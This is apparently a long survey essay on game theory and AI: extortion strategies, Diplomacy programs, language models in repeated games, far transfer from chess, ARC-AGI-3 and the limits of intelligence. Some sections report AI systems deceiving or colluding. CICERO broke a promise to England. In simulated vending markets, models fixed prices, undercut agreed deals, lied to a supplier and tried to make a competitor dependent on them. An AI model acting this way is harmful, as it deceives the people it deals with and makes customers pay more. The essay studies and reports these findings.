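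Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski reported in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014) that extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than generous programs, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found the opposite in a longer experiment whose participants knew they were playing a computer. More than half the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The participants' knowledge probably mattered, since punishing a program that cannot learn will not make it more cooperative.

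Human extortioners can also succeed, according to *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* identifies one condition that helps them. However, *Outlearning extortioners* describes "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner maximises its own score by offering a fair split.

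Extortionate strategies have done less well in tournaments, where they meet one another as well as more pliable opponents. Knight and colleagues added to Axelrod's second tournament a set of strategies of Press and Dyson's general type, which ended up spread throughout the ranking. The winner was a generous strategy of this type, which lets its opponent have the larger share when cooperation breaks down.

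### Ismail's theorem

A mathematical argument by the economist Mehmet Ismail seems to put a limit on what a machine could achieve in such games. Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, proves that four assumptions about a human and a machine cannot all be true:

- The machine is superhuman. It outperforms the human in some game, the human never outperforms it in any game, and in every game it can score at least as much as people average when they play each other.
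- The human can see the machine's strategy, much as a chess player might consult an engine during a game.
- The human is rational, and chooses whatever scores most against that strategy.
- The machine cannot predict what the human will do.

To *outperform* a player means to score more than that player when the two play a game in both roles. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue, and the total grows as the game goes on. With six turns, the scores are:

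| Who stops | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player, turn 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second player, turn 2 | 1 | 4 |
| First player, turn 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Second player, turn 4 | 3 | 6 |
| First player, turn 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Second player, turn 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody | 8 | 7 |

On turn 6 the second player would rather stop and take 8 than continue and get 7. The first player, expecting this, would stop on turn 5 and take 6 instead of 5. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so two players who reason this way stop on the first turn and score 2 and 1.

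People usually continue past the first turn. Ismail calculates from a review of experiments that they would average more than 4.3 points in a game of this length. A superhuman machine has to be able to match that, so it can't stop on the first turn almost every time.

The human can see when the machine is set to stop, and stops one turn earlier. If the machine moves second and is set to stop on turn 4, the human stops on turn 3 and wins 4 to 3. If the machine moves first and is set to stop on turn 5, the human stops on turn 4 and wins 6 to 3. A machine that always continues loses 8 to 5 when it moves first and 8 to 7 when it moves second. The machine would do better to stop one turn before the human, but it cannot predict when the human will stop. The human outperforms it, so the machine is not superhuman.

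The proof works because one player sees the other's plan and hides their own. Anyone with that advantage would win this game, including a second machine, so the theorem has little to do with the difference between human and machine intelligence. People also couldn't count on having that advantage. Ismail shows that any three of the four assumptions are consistent, so a machine that keeps its strategy secret could satisfy his definition of superhuman.

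The theorem would still hold if a machine outperformed people in chess, business negotiations and nearly everything else, provided there was one game in which it did not. Ismail's definition is very demanding because it compares the two players' scores with each other. Tit-for-tat fails by this standard because anyone who knows when the match ends can defect in the last round and finish five points ahead. Ismail acknowledges that he considers only one human and one machine.

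King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) quotes his starting point, that a system should reach superhuman performance in general-sum games before anyone calls it general. This demand is reasonable, and experiments can show whether a system meets it without relying on the theorem.

### Programs that need a partner

Self-play suits two-player zero-sum games, because an opponent's mistakes can only help a program that has learned to play perfectly. In a cooperative game, a partner who departs from the expected play can ruin the result. For example, two people walking towards each other in a corridor will pass if both step to their own left or both to their own right, and collide otherwise. A program that practises with copies of itself might learn always to step left, which avoids every collision with a copy. It would then collide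 with every partner who had learned to step right, although both had learned a perfect solution.

Carroll and colleagues tested how well programs cooperate with people in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a cramped kitchen, where they have to put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. Programs trained by self-play worked very well with their own copies but much worse with people, who moved differently from the copies. A program that had practised with an imitation of human play did better with people. Strouse and colleagues later got good results without human data in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) by training a program with many different partners, including half-trained ones, so that it had to adapt to clumsy behaviour.

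In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The team can score up to 25 points. Programs can invent private codes for these hints, such as naming a colour to mean "play your newest card". In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu and colleagues reported that programs trained with a leading self-play method scored about 24 when playing with themselves, but averaged only about 2.5 when paired with programs from separate training runs of the same method. They then changed the training to discourage codes that depend on arbitrary labels. In their best version, programs from separate runs scored about 22 together.

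People don't always like playing with a program that scores well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play with one of these improved programs and with an older one that followed handwritten rules. The teams scored about the same with either program, but people clearly preferred the rule-based one, partly because they could understand what it was doing.

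In Diplomacy, seven players compete as the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They write their orders in secret and carry them out simultaneously. A unit usually needs support from other units to take a defended province, and since all seven players start with similar forces, a player needs help from rivals to get ahead.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA by self-play, with no records of human games. It became superhuman at a two-player version in which France fights Austria. They then used the same method to train it for the seven-player game, without messages, and put one copy among six programs that had learned from human games. DORA took about 11% of the points, less than the average player's one-seventh (14%). When one of the human-like programs played among six copies of DORA, it did much worse still. Both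 kinds of program had learned customs, such as whom to support and when to retaliate, that only worked among players who shared them.

### CICERO

Meta's next program, CICERO, could also negotiate. In the full game of Diplomacy, players exchange private messages before each turn, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta described the program in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022). On each turn, CICERO

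1. predicts every player's moves from the position and the messages so far;
2. searches for moves that do well against these predictions, and updates the predictions as the search goes on;
3. uses a language model, trained on messages from over 40,000 human games, to write to other players in line with its own plan and the moves it hopes they will make;
4. discards messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would damage its position.

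The second step has a safeguard against DORA's problem. A plan loses value the further it departs from human play, so the program chooses each move with a probability proportional to

(human probability of the move) × e^(value / λ)

where λ sets the strength of the pull towards human behaviour. Suppose people would choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and the program values them at 0.2 and 0.3. With λ at 0.1, it plays A 77% of the time, even though B looks better. With λ at 0.02, it plays B 94% of the time. A large λ therefore keeps the program within the customs of human players, and a small one allows it to pursue whatever looks best on the board.

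CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. These results are excellent but not superhuman. Negotiation periods lasted only five minutes, which may have favoured a program that could conduct six conversations at once.

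Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much the conversations contributed to these results in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), using two dozen new games that took over 200 hours of human players' time. They translated messages into a formal representation of their meaning to compare what players had promised or proposed with what those players actually did. CICERO consistently outplayed the humans but was worse at persuading and deceiving other players. The researchers concluded that it won mainly by strategy.

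"Strategy" here includes predicting which neighbour will help and which is about to attack, so it already involves a good deal of social skill. CICERO did not need exceptional charm because the rules gave its rivals reasons to cooperate. A country under attack from two sides, for example, will often accept help from anybody. The program was also not always a trustworthy ally. Meta called it largely honest, but in *AI deception* (2023) Park and colleagues describe a game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea and then promised England its protection there.

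### Language models in repeated games

Language models such as GPT-4 learn mostly from human writing, so they may have learned more about human customs than DORA did. Akata and colleagues tested several in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). The models generally did well in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, where self-interest is enough for a decent score. But, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, GPT-4 responded to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game, even if the other player went back to cooperating.

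GPT-4 had more trouble with a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Taking turns is a fair solution, and people often find it. When its opponent alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even though it could predict the alternation when asked. It coordinated much better, including with people, once the researchers told it to predict the other player's choice before making its own.

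Payne and Alloui-Cros ran a modern version of Axelrod's tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, and strategies that scored well had more copies in the next phase. They also varied the chance that a match would end after each round, which changes how much cooperation is worth.

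Let *w* be the chance of another round, and suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat. A player who always cooperates expects a total of 3/(1 − w) points. A player who always defects expects 5 + w/(1 − w), and a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating expects 5/(1 − w²). Constant cooperation beats constant defection when w is above 1/2 and beats alternation when w is above 2/3. If matches have a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, w is 0.9 or 0.75, and constant cooperation scores highest of the three. If the chance of ending is 75%, w is 0.25, and a constant defector expects 5.33 points against 4 for a constant cooperator.

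When the chance of the game ending was 75%, Google's Gemini models adapted by cooperating on only about 2% of moves. OpenAI's models still cooperated on about 96%, and other players exploited them badly. The ruthless Gemini models showed better judgement in this experiment, because a player who expects no further rounds gains little from a good reputation. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to resume cooperating after a betrayal.

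### Price agreements in simulated markets

Sellers who agree to keep prices high face a prisoner's dilemma. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, language models run competing vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. All three were paying $1.50 for a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch article, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, waited until the others agreed, and then charged $2.14.

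Sol had a clear incentive to undercut its rivals. Suppose 300 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine, or split evenly if prices are equal. At $2.15, each seller makes 65 cents on 100 bottles, or $65. By charging a cent less, Sol would sell all 300 and make $192, until its rivals responded. But Sol's betrayal did not win it the competition. Opus 5 finished the year with the highest average balance, $11,182.

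Claude models have started agreements of this kind themselves. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and lied to a supplier that it had a lower quote. In an earlier test that Futurism reported, Claude organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 and sent competitors to expensive suppliers.

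Models do the same in other simulated markets. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes auctions with three buyers, three sellers and a message channel. Every model tested used the channel to agree on minimum prices without being told to.

A cartel counts as cooperation under the definition used here, but its customers pay higher prices. Someone who wants AI systems to be more cooperative therefore needs to specify whom they should cooperate with.

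These simulations don't establish that collusion and deceit are the best way to make money, either. *Andon Labs*, Distill Intelligence's summary of that company's findings, says that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deceiving anyone. The models also miss a lot of legitimate profit. For Vending-Bench 2, a related test with a single vending business, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 a year. That much room for improvement suggests that a seller could gain more by running its own business better than by cheating its rivals, though the estimate may not apply to a street with three competing machines.

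### Do stronger models cooperate more?

The broadest comparison so far is Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. The models differed rather little in strategic reasoning and in games of pure coordination. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, their rates of cooperation ran from 1.5% to 71.5%. Three of them show how differently they behaved:

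| Model | Overall cooperation | After the opponent cooperates | After the opponent defects | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played something close to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until it had nothing to lose by defecting, then defected every time. Anyone who watched only the first nine rounds would think the two were almost equally good partners. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated with anyone.

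Larger models cooperated more within some families. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than the small GPT-5 models. Newer models were not consistently more cooperative than older ones. Google's rate rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash, while the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Affonso warns that a company switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see its model defect 33 times as often, but on these figures defections would roughly double, from 50% of moves to 94%.

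Overall, a model's developer was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than its size, generation or reasoning ability. This suggests that training strongly influences cooperation, separately from its effect on skill.

The comparison between large and small models is imperfect because Affonso's nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, and only once in each condition, whereas the smaller models also played one another. A model that copies its opponent will cooperate less among defectors, so some of the gap in overall cooperation rates may come from the opponents. It is fairer to compare how models respond to cooperation and defection, and the difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is still very large on that measure. Economists have found that groups of people with higher test scores sustain more cooperation in repeated games, but we can't assume the same of AI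 models when a developer can change their behaviour so much between versions.

People also pay attention to whether they will meet a partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), they cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners kept changing. Most of the language models responded little to this difference. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%). If a model cooperates with strangers as readily as with long-term partners, a stranger can defect once, earn 5 points and move on without facing retaliation.

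## Does strength at a game carry over to anything else?

A language model's behaviour in a ten-round game matters mainly if the model behaves the same way elsewhere, and we can also ask whether skill at chess or Go carries over to other tasks. Psychologists call it *far transfer* when improvement in one skill carries over to a quite different one. They have looked for it in chess players, and recent work on AI allows a similar test of machines.

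### Chess players

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined 19 studies with about 1,800 participants. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The correlations with short-term memory, processing speed and general knowledge were almost the same. A correlation of 0.24 means that two measures share about 6% of their variation (0.24²). If someone is one standard deviation better at chess than the average participant, the best guess is that their reasoning is 0.24 standard deviations above average, or less than 4 points on an IQ scale.

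The correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning was 0.32 among young players but only 0.11 among adults, and 0.32 among unrated players but 0.14 among rated ones. Practice may gradually come to matter more than reasoning ability. But selection could produce the same pattern. If children who find chess hard give it up, ability will seem less important among the players who remain. Height is similarly a poor guide to who scores most in a professional basketball league, because most short players never got in and those who did are unusually good at something else.

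The correlation could arise because chess improves reasoning, or because people who reason well are more likely to take up chess and succeed at it. Researchers can separate the two by teaching chess to children who did not choose it. In *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (2016), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess teaching. Children who had chess lessons scored an average of 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who did not. The difference was 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. A gain of 0.34 would move a child from the middle of the class to ahead of 63% of it, which would be a large improvement from a few dozen hours of chess.

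Most of these studies, however, compared the chess players with children who carried on with their usual lessons. Any new activity with an enthusiastic teacher may raise test scores for a while. Researchers can check for this with an *active control group*, which gets something equally new. In *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017), Sala and Gobet gave one group of pupils 25 hours of chess, taught another group checkers and taught a third neither game. The three groups, totalling 233 pupils, did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving. A second experiment with Go in place of checkers also found no significant difference, though with only 52 pupils it could easily have missed a small one.

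A much larger trial found no benefit, even though it had no active control group. For *Chess in Schools* (2016), John Jerrim and colleagues randomly assigned 100 English primary schools either to teach 30 hours of chess or to carry on as usual. About 4,000 pupils took part. A year after the lessons ended, those who had learned chess did no better at mathematics than the others. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet describe a similar pattern for music lessons and memory training, in which better-designed studies find smaller benefits.

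One reason may be that much of what a chess master learns has no use elsewhere. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly when the position came from a real game, and a beginner placed about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Years of play had taught the master to recognise chess patterns without improving memory in general.

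### The program and the method

Three things might carry over from a game-playing machine to other tasks: the trained program, the method that produced it, or a general ability to solve problems.

A program trained for one game is of no use for anything else. Stockfish cannot play checkers or plan a journey. AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go, because its designers built its inputs and outputs around the board and pieces of chess. *Learning to Play* contrasts AlphaZero with programs for general game playing, a field in which Stanford University researchers organise competitions. These programs receive the rules of a game in a formal language and generate their own inputs and outputs from them. This makes them more general than AlphaZero in this respect, but somebody still has to write out the complete rules.

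The method has travelled much further. DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search to three kinds of problem that nobody would normally call games:

| System | What counts as a move | What supplies the score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | One multiplication in a procedure for multiplying grids of numbers | The number of multiplications needed |
| AlphaDev (2023) | One instruction in a short computer program | Tests of whether the program works and how fast it runs |
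| AlphaProof (2024) | One step in a mathematical proof | Software that checks every step |

AlphaTensor searches for quicker ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The school method needs 8 multiplications for two 2×2 grids. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4×4 grid is a 2×2 grid of smaller grids, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaTensor's game starts from a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the whole task. Each move subtracts a simpler array that corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. Each move loses a point, so the procedure with the fewest multiplications scores highest. AlphaTensor found a procedure for 4×4 grids that uses 47 multiplications, though it works only in a special arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

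AlphaDev shortened a routine for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17, and engineers added its routines to a widely used programming library. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the program needed up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. In both projects, a computer could score attempts quickly without human judgement, so each program could learn from a very large number of its own attempts.

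Chess and Go suit this method for four reasons:

- The rules never change.
- A computer can work out the exact result of any move at almost no cost, so it has a perfect simulator.
- Both players see the whole position.
- The game ends with a clear score.

Programs can sometimes play well even when some information is hidden. Noam Brown, quoted in Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World*, complained that most AI researchers had neglected hidden information, although most real strategic interactions involve it. He had already helped build Libratus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2017. But poker still has fixed rules, a perfect simulator and a clear score.

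### Can simulation replace experience?

Timothy B. Lee argues in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* (Understanding AI) that most real tasks have no accurate simulator. Chess played on a computer is still the real game, but driving in a simulated city is a different and probably easier problem than real driving. The simulation's builders have to collect data from the world to make it more realistic, which is the slow work that self-play was supposed to avoid.

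Lee's main example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When Lee wrote, its cars crashed much less often than the average human driver but had trouble following directions from police officers. An accurate simulation of an officer directing traffic would have to include the officer's brain. Waymo's passenger service also avoided freeways then. It began using them in November 2025, so some of the limits Lee described were temporary, but by then the company had far more real driving to learn from.

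Other tasks are harder still. A government planning an invasion can't deduce the morale of the defending soldiers from first principles or hold practice invasions to find out. A new rocket may fail at launch because of a fault its engineers didn't think to include in their simulations.

One of Lee's readers, Isaac King, replied that the real world also follows fixed rules, the laws of physics, so a program could practise in a simulation of them. This doesn't solve the problem of the defending soldiers, because nobody can work out from the laws of physics alone how many there are or what they are thinking.

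A better reply is that a simulator can be useful without being accurate. OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in simulations that randomly varied friction, size and other properties. The hand learned to cope with these variations, and real conditions were similar enough for it to succeed, though it solved the most difficult scrambles only about 20% of the time. Lee accepts this example but doubts that the approach extends to complex tasks.

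Programs can also predict people without simulating their brains. CICERO learned to negotiate from records of human Diplomacy games, and Leela's odds networks trained against an imitation of human play. This weakens Lee's claim that predicting people in business or contract negotiations is far beyond today's computers. This approach doesn't help much with an invasion, because there are few comparable cases to learn from. Machines may also gather real experience faster than Lee allows. If one driverless taxi encounters a new kind of roadworks, its maker can use the recording to improve every taxi in the fleet.

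Lee's argument is therefore strongest for rare events that depend on facts nobody has recorded. It also concerns only one route to superhuman performance. A system with enough general ability might learn a new task from a little real experience, as people do, rather than from billions of simulated attempts.

### Unfamiliar games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that AI systems are nowhere near this kind of general ability. They point out that programs that have mastered one game often fail at new ones. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their case against the main methods. A program that learned by trial and error may fail if the colours on the screen change. Programs that plan ahead need a fast, accurate simulator, which most video games don't provide. Language models have completed some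 well-known games, but usually with extra software that people wrote for each game.

A language model faces "almost certain failure" in a game it has not seen before, according to a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. One kind of program needs about four million key presses, or 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, whereas people usually work out a new game in under ten hours. Togelius and his colleagues propose testing whether a system can win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on them, in roughly the time a human needs. They suggest that AI succeeds at programming because programming is like a game with clear rules and immediate feedback, on which the models have trained extensively.

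Other tests gave similar results. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapted a collection of arcade-style games for language models. Togelius, a co-author, said of such a test in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* that all the models fail. In *AI GameStore* (2026), the best models scored under 10% of the human average on most of 100 games.

Another test of unfamiliar games has since produced much better results. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and even the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule for each level:

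score = (human's actions / program's actions)²

Programs are scored against the second-best of ten people playing for the first time, and the score can't exceed 100%. A program that takes twice as many actions as that person scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. The best model's score at release was 0.50% after ARC Prize rescored the results, so it must have left nearly all the levels unfinished.

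| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not given |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the small news site Paktechstan, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has selected. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long records. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness.

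The Standard figure is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapter doesn't tell the model how to play any particular game. A person who forgot most of their reasoning after each move would also do badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. By contrast, with a harness written for a particular game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

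ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra reduced unfamiliar games to compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the position and plan moves. In effect, it built a simulator, which Lee says most real tasks lack. It could do this because the games are small and follow consistent rules, so a modest number of experiments is enough to work out how they behave.

Companies may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than it on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), which predates GPT-6 Astra, found little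 evidence that models improved at a complex board game when they played it repeatedly.

The claim of almost certain failure is therefore out of date for small turn-based puzzles. It may still be true of the long commercial games in Togelius's proposed test, many of which require quick reactions or some understanding of a story. Google DeepMind is developing agents called SIMA for such games, but says only that their skills "may one day transfer" to real problems (Google DeepMind, 2026).

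Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not show that mastering a game produces general ability, because language models learn from a huge variety of text and tasks and then apply what they have learned to games. Studies of people are also consistent with general ability helping with games rather than the reverse, since good reasoners tend to be somewhat better at chess, but chess lessons do not seem to make children better reasoners.

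### Professional chess after the engines

Superior skill might also bring success indirectly, if other people gave the best player money or authority. Chess is a useful case because engines have been much stronger than humans for years. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) studied how engines changed professional chess, partly by analysing 271 hours of commentary on 11 major tournaments between 2013 and 2024.

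Chess engines have gained one kind of authority, in that players and commentators now treat their evaluations as the final word on whether a move is good. At the 2013 world championship the commentators worked without engines, and viewers running one at home could immediately see the commentators' mistakes. Since 2014, broadcasts have usually shown an engine evaluation bar, and commentators quickly withdraw an opinion that conflicts with it. When they praise a move that the engine rates lower, they often call it good "practically speaking". Professionals also memorise long sequences of moves from engine analysis.

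No chess engine is a grandmaster or has won the human world championship. People run the tournaments, award the titles and forbid players to consult engines during games. They also argue about who should control the sport. Magnus Carlsen gave up his world title after FIDE refused his demands for more games and faster time limits. The website Chess.com, meanwhile, set up competing events with large prizes. Engines had no part in these disputes, despite their strength at chess. Much of the new money has gone to people who use engines to make chess entertaining, including commentators who are not especially strong players.

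Anicker thinks professional chess has survived because its audience cares more about human struggle than about perfect moves. He expects other fields to go differently. A patient wants the correct diagnosis and has little reason to prefer a human radiologist who makes more mistakes. If an AI system were clearly better, hospitals would have reason to pay for it, though the money would go to the system's owner.

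Chess also provides no evidence about a stronger player with aims beyond the game, a possibility that worries people who fear superhuman AI. Stockfish has no such aims and has never tried to enter a tournament, win a prize or change the rules. Its exclusion from human chess shows that people can withhold titles and money from a stronger player that doesn't seek them, but not that they could withhold them from one that does.

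## Where does more intelligence stop paying outside games?

The many draws between top chess engines suggest that chess has a ceiling, though it lies far above the best human play. In an April 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that many other tasks have a much lower ceiling and that trained people are already close to it. They expected AI to gain no meaningful lead over trained people at forecasting or persuasion. Several experiments in 2026 bear on those predictions.

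### Why most tasks may differ from chess

In his slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability: computational, intrinsic and knowledge limits. Chess is his example of a computational limit, since nobody can work through enough variations in the time available. His example of an intrinsic limit is writing, presumably because more thought can't improve a clear and accurate letter much. Medical research runs into a knowledge limit, because researchers have to give a drug to patients and wait to learn whether it works, however hard they think about it.

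Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess. In their essay, he and Kapoor accept that people are slow, and that a person helping a chess engine can hardly do better than defer to it. But they say that few real tasks need long calculations at high speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. They also doubt that societies would let AI systems rapidly scale up experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy, so they expect the knowledge that depends on such experiments to still arrive slowly.

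They expect forecasting and persuasion to have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that remains however well one reasons, because the outcome is partly random. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows what this implies. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

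p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Part of a forecast's expected error comes from randomness in the event itself, and only the rest depends on the forecaster. If the true probability is 70%, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, so perfect judgement reduces the error by less than 5% in this case.

Such a small improvement can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays $1 if an event happens. The perfect forecaster expects to make 10 cents per contract, a return of 17%.

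The irreducible part also depends on what the forecaster knows. If half of these events really have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance, a better-informed forecaster who can tell them apart has an expected score of 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is below the supposed minimum of 0.21. We therefore can't find the ceiling from the errors of today's best forecasters, because some of what looks like chance to them may come from information they lack.

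### Predicting a pinball

Some uncertainty would remain even with the best measurements that physics allows. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, demonstrates this with an idealised game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, which each have a radius *R* of 2 cm and are separated by a distance *L* of 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

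1. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d*. Because the disk is curved, the ball strikes it where the surface faces a slightly different way, with an angle that differs by at least *d*/*R*.
2. The ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, which doubles the error in its direction to at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. By the time the ball has travelled the distance *L* to the next disk, it is off course by at least 2*dL*/*R*.

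With these measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error of 10^−10 metres, about the size of an atom, becomes after 12 bounces

10^−10 m × 5^12 ≈ 0.024 m = 2.4 cm

This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of one could miss it. Aiming more precisely can't help much, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed and direction less certain as its position becomes more certain.

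Extra precision also helps very little before that point. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it by the fourth bounce, and placing it a million times more precisely only delays this to the twelfth. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that similar limits apply to some predictions people care about, such as how a human brain will behave.

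The calculation doesn't show how close people are to the ceiling in other fields, or that success requires long-range prediction. AI Impacts points out that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which mostly keeps it out of the chaotic part of the board.

Frequent correction can also replace long-range prediction. A player who can see the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce needs to predict only one bounce ahead, and the error stays at around half a millimetre however long the game lasts. Someone who can't make such corrections may still be able to hedge. A farmer who can't tell in March whether August will be dry can build a reservoir at a known cost and have water if it is.

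In a chaotic world, access and resources can matter more than foresight. Greater intelligence could help an agent find better ways to steer or hedge, but the farmer still needs land and money for the reservoir, and the pinball player has to be able to touch the ball.

### Long-term plans

Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about prediction in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the Windows on Theory essay that also points out that humans in conflict with an AI could use other AI systems. They use the argument to distinguish short-term tasks, whose results people can judge on completion, from long-term strategy. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but a company can't know whether its ten-year strategy is good without trying it.

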